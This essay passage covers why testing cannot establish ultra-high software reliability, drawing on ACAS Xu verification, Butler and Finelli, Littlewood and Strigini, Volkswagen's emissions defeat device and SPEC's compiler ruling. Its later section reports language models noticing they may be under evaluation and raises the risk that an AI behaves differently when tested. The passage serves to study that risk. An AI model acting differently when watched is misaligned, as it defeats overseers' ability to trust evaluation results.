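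Reluplex rounds its own arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues don't claim that its answers are completely guaranteed. Even a correct advisory at one moment doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore analysed whole encounters, combining proofs about a network's advisories with a calculation of every position the aircraft could reach by following them. It verified the safety of two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X.

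In the worst case, the time needed to check a property of even a simple network grows exponentially with the number of units. Better methods have shortened some proofs. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that a proof about one ACAS Xu network took Reluplex 366 seconds and the fastest method 17 seconds. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but mostly to prove that tiny changes to a single image can't alter its label.

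Besides size, an obstacle is that some conditions can't be defined as ranges of input values. A computer can search "near and approaching from the left" because it is a range of distances and angles, but there is no such range for "the image shows a runway" or "the user is asking for honest advice". Developers depend much more on testing for networks that handle conditions like these.

### How much testing would be enough

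Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero, since it may just have been lucky. If it fails with probability p on each test, the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result by setting this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

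The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If p were higher than 3/n, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. So if ACAS Xu had passed all 1.5 million simulated encounters, its developers could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that it fails in at most two encounters per million.

Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion hours of operation. To support a claim that a system meets this target by testing alone, someone would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

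Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. With a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, a tester running one copy of the system would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They calculated that someone who knows only that a program has run for time t₀ without failing should put the chance of it running for a further time t without failing at t₀/(t + t₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of getting through a ten-hour flight is about 99 percent, which no airline would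 accept.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at the target rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the target isn't absurdly strict.

None of this depends on whether the software is a neural network. Both papers are about programs that people wrote, and they considered several ways round the problem:

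- **Finding and fixing faults.** The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair takes longer to reach and achieves less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair can also add a new fault, so the count of failure-free hours has to start again.
- **Running several versions.** If separately written versions failed independently, combining them would make failures extremely rare. In experiments, they tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.
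- **Relying on a good method.** If a way of developing software has succeeded ten times out of ten, someone with no other evidence should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time.
- **Testing faster than real time.** This works for a system that needs to act only rarely, but a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second.

Faster computers have since made more simulated testing possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that people then have to worry more about whether the simulation is realistic and the program judging the results is correct. They thought their basic conclusion still held.

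Authorities approve flight software without asking for a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". DO-178C instead requires more tracing, reviewing and testing as the possible harm increases. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 2011 that hardly anyone had collected evidence of how well such practices work. They also noted that some people had used the pair's own argument to defend these practices, on the grounds that nobody could do better.

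Testing alone can't show that flight software is safe enough, whether it is ordinary code or a neural network, so the case for treating the two differently has to rest on other evidence. Ordinary software has traced requirements, reviewed code and decades of use in airliners. The ACAS Xu networks instead have proofs of at least some properties. A large network with neither kind of evidence has only its test results and, later, perhaps a service record.

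### Software that behaves differently under test

The calculation also depends on the tests matching the operational profile, which is the range and frequency of inputs the system receives in actual use, and on the system behaving the same way in testing as it does in use.

The first assumption often fails by accident. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A compiler's reliability also depends on the programs it compiles. The LLVM bugs that random programs exposed hardly ever made ordinary packages fail their tests, so a failure rate measured on one kind of program is a poor guide to the rate on the other.

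The second assumption can fail even for deterministic software. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers. When the readings fitted a test, the software switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

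The software would have given the same misleading result in every repeated test. Repeatability therefore does not make this assumption any safer.

A milder example involves an Intel compiler. In February 2024, SPEC, which publishes standard programs for comparing computers' speed, ruled that the compiler had used advance knowledge of one of those programs and its data. According to SPEC's note on one 2023 result, the compiler applied a transformation of "narrow applicability" that made this program faster. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) found the same note on well over 2,000 results, and Tom's Hardware put the number above 2,600. SPEC stopped publishing new results that use the optimisation but kept the old ones for reference.

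SPEC objected because buyers use the benchmark to estimate how fast their own programs will run, and most programs wouldn't have gained from this transformation. It didn't accuse the compiler of producing wrong answers. ServeTheHome notes that the transformation affected only one test in the set, so the overall scores probably changed little.

In both of these cases, people wrote the code that responded to the test, but language models can respond to tests without anyone writing such code. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be undergoing a test in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were odd. Anthropic still considered the model safe but took the result as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra later mentioned being evaluated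 much more often in its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tendency to recognise evaluations grew further in GPT-6.2 Astra, which worried Mowshowitz in November 2026.

Given these findings, developers can no longer take the second assumption for granted. The findings don't show that any of the models cheated, because a model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise. In a passage added a few days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

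DO-178C's tracing rules offer some protection against code like Volkswagen's, which detected when a car was being tested. A reviewer who found a flight program checking whether it was in a laboratory would ask which requirement called for that check. Reviewers can't trace a network's weights to requirements in the same way. A proof that covers every input in a range would also protect against such behavior, since it applies to both test inputs and real ones, but no one can yet write down most of the properties to prove for a language model.

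The remaining option is to test under conditions the system can't distinguish from real use. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads. Developers of language models can similarly monitor their models in use, as OpenAI did when it noticed ChatGPT's flattery, but this detects a fault only after users have encountered it.
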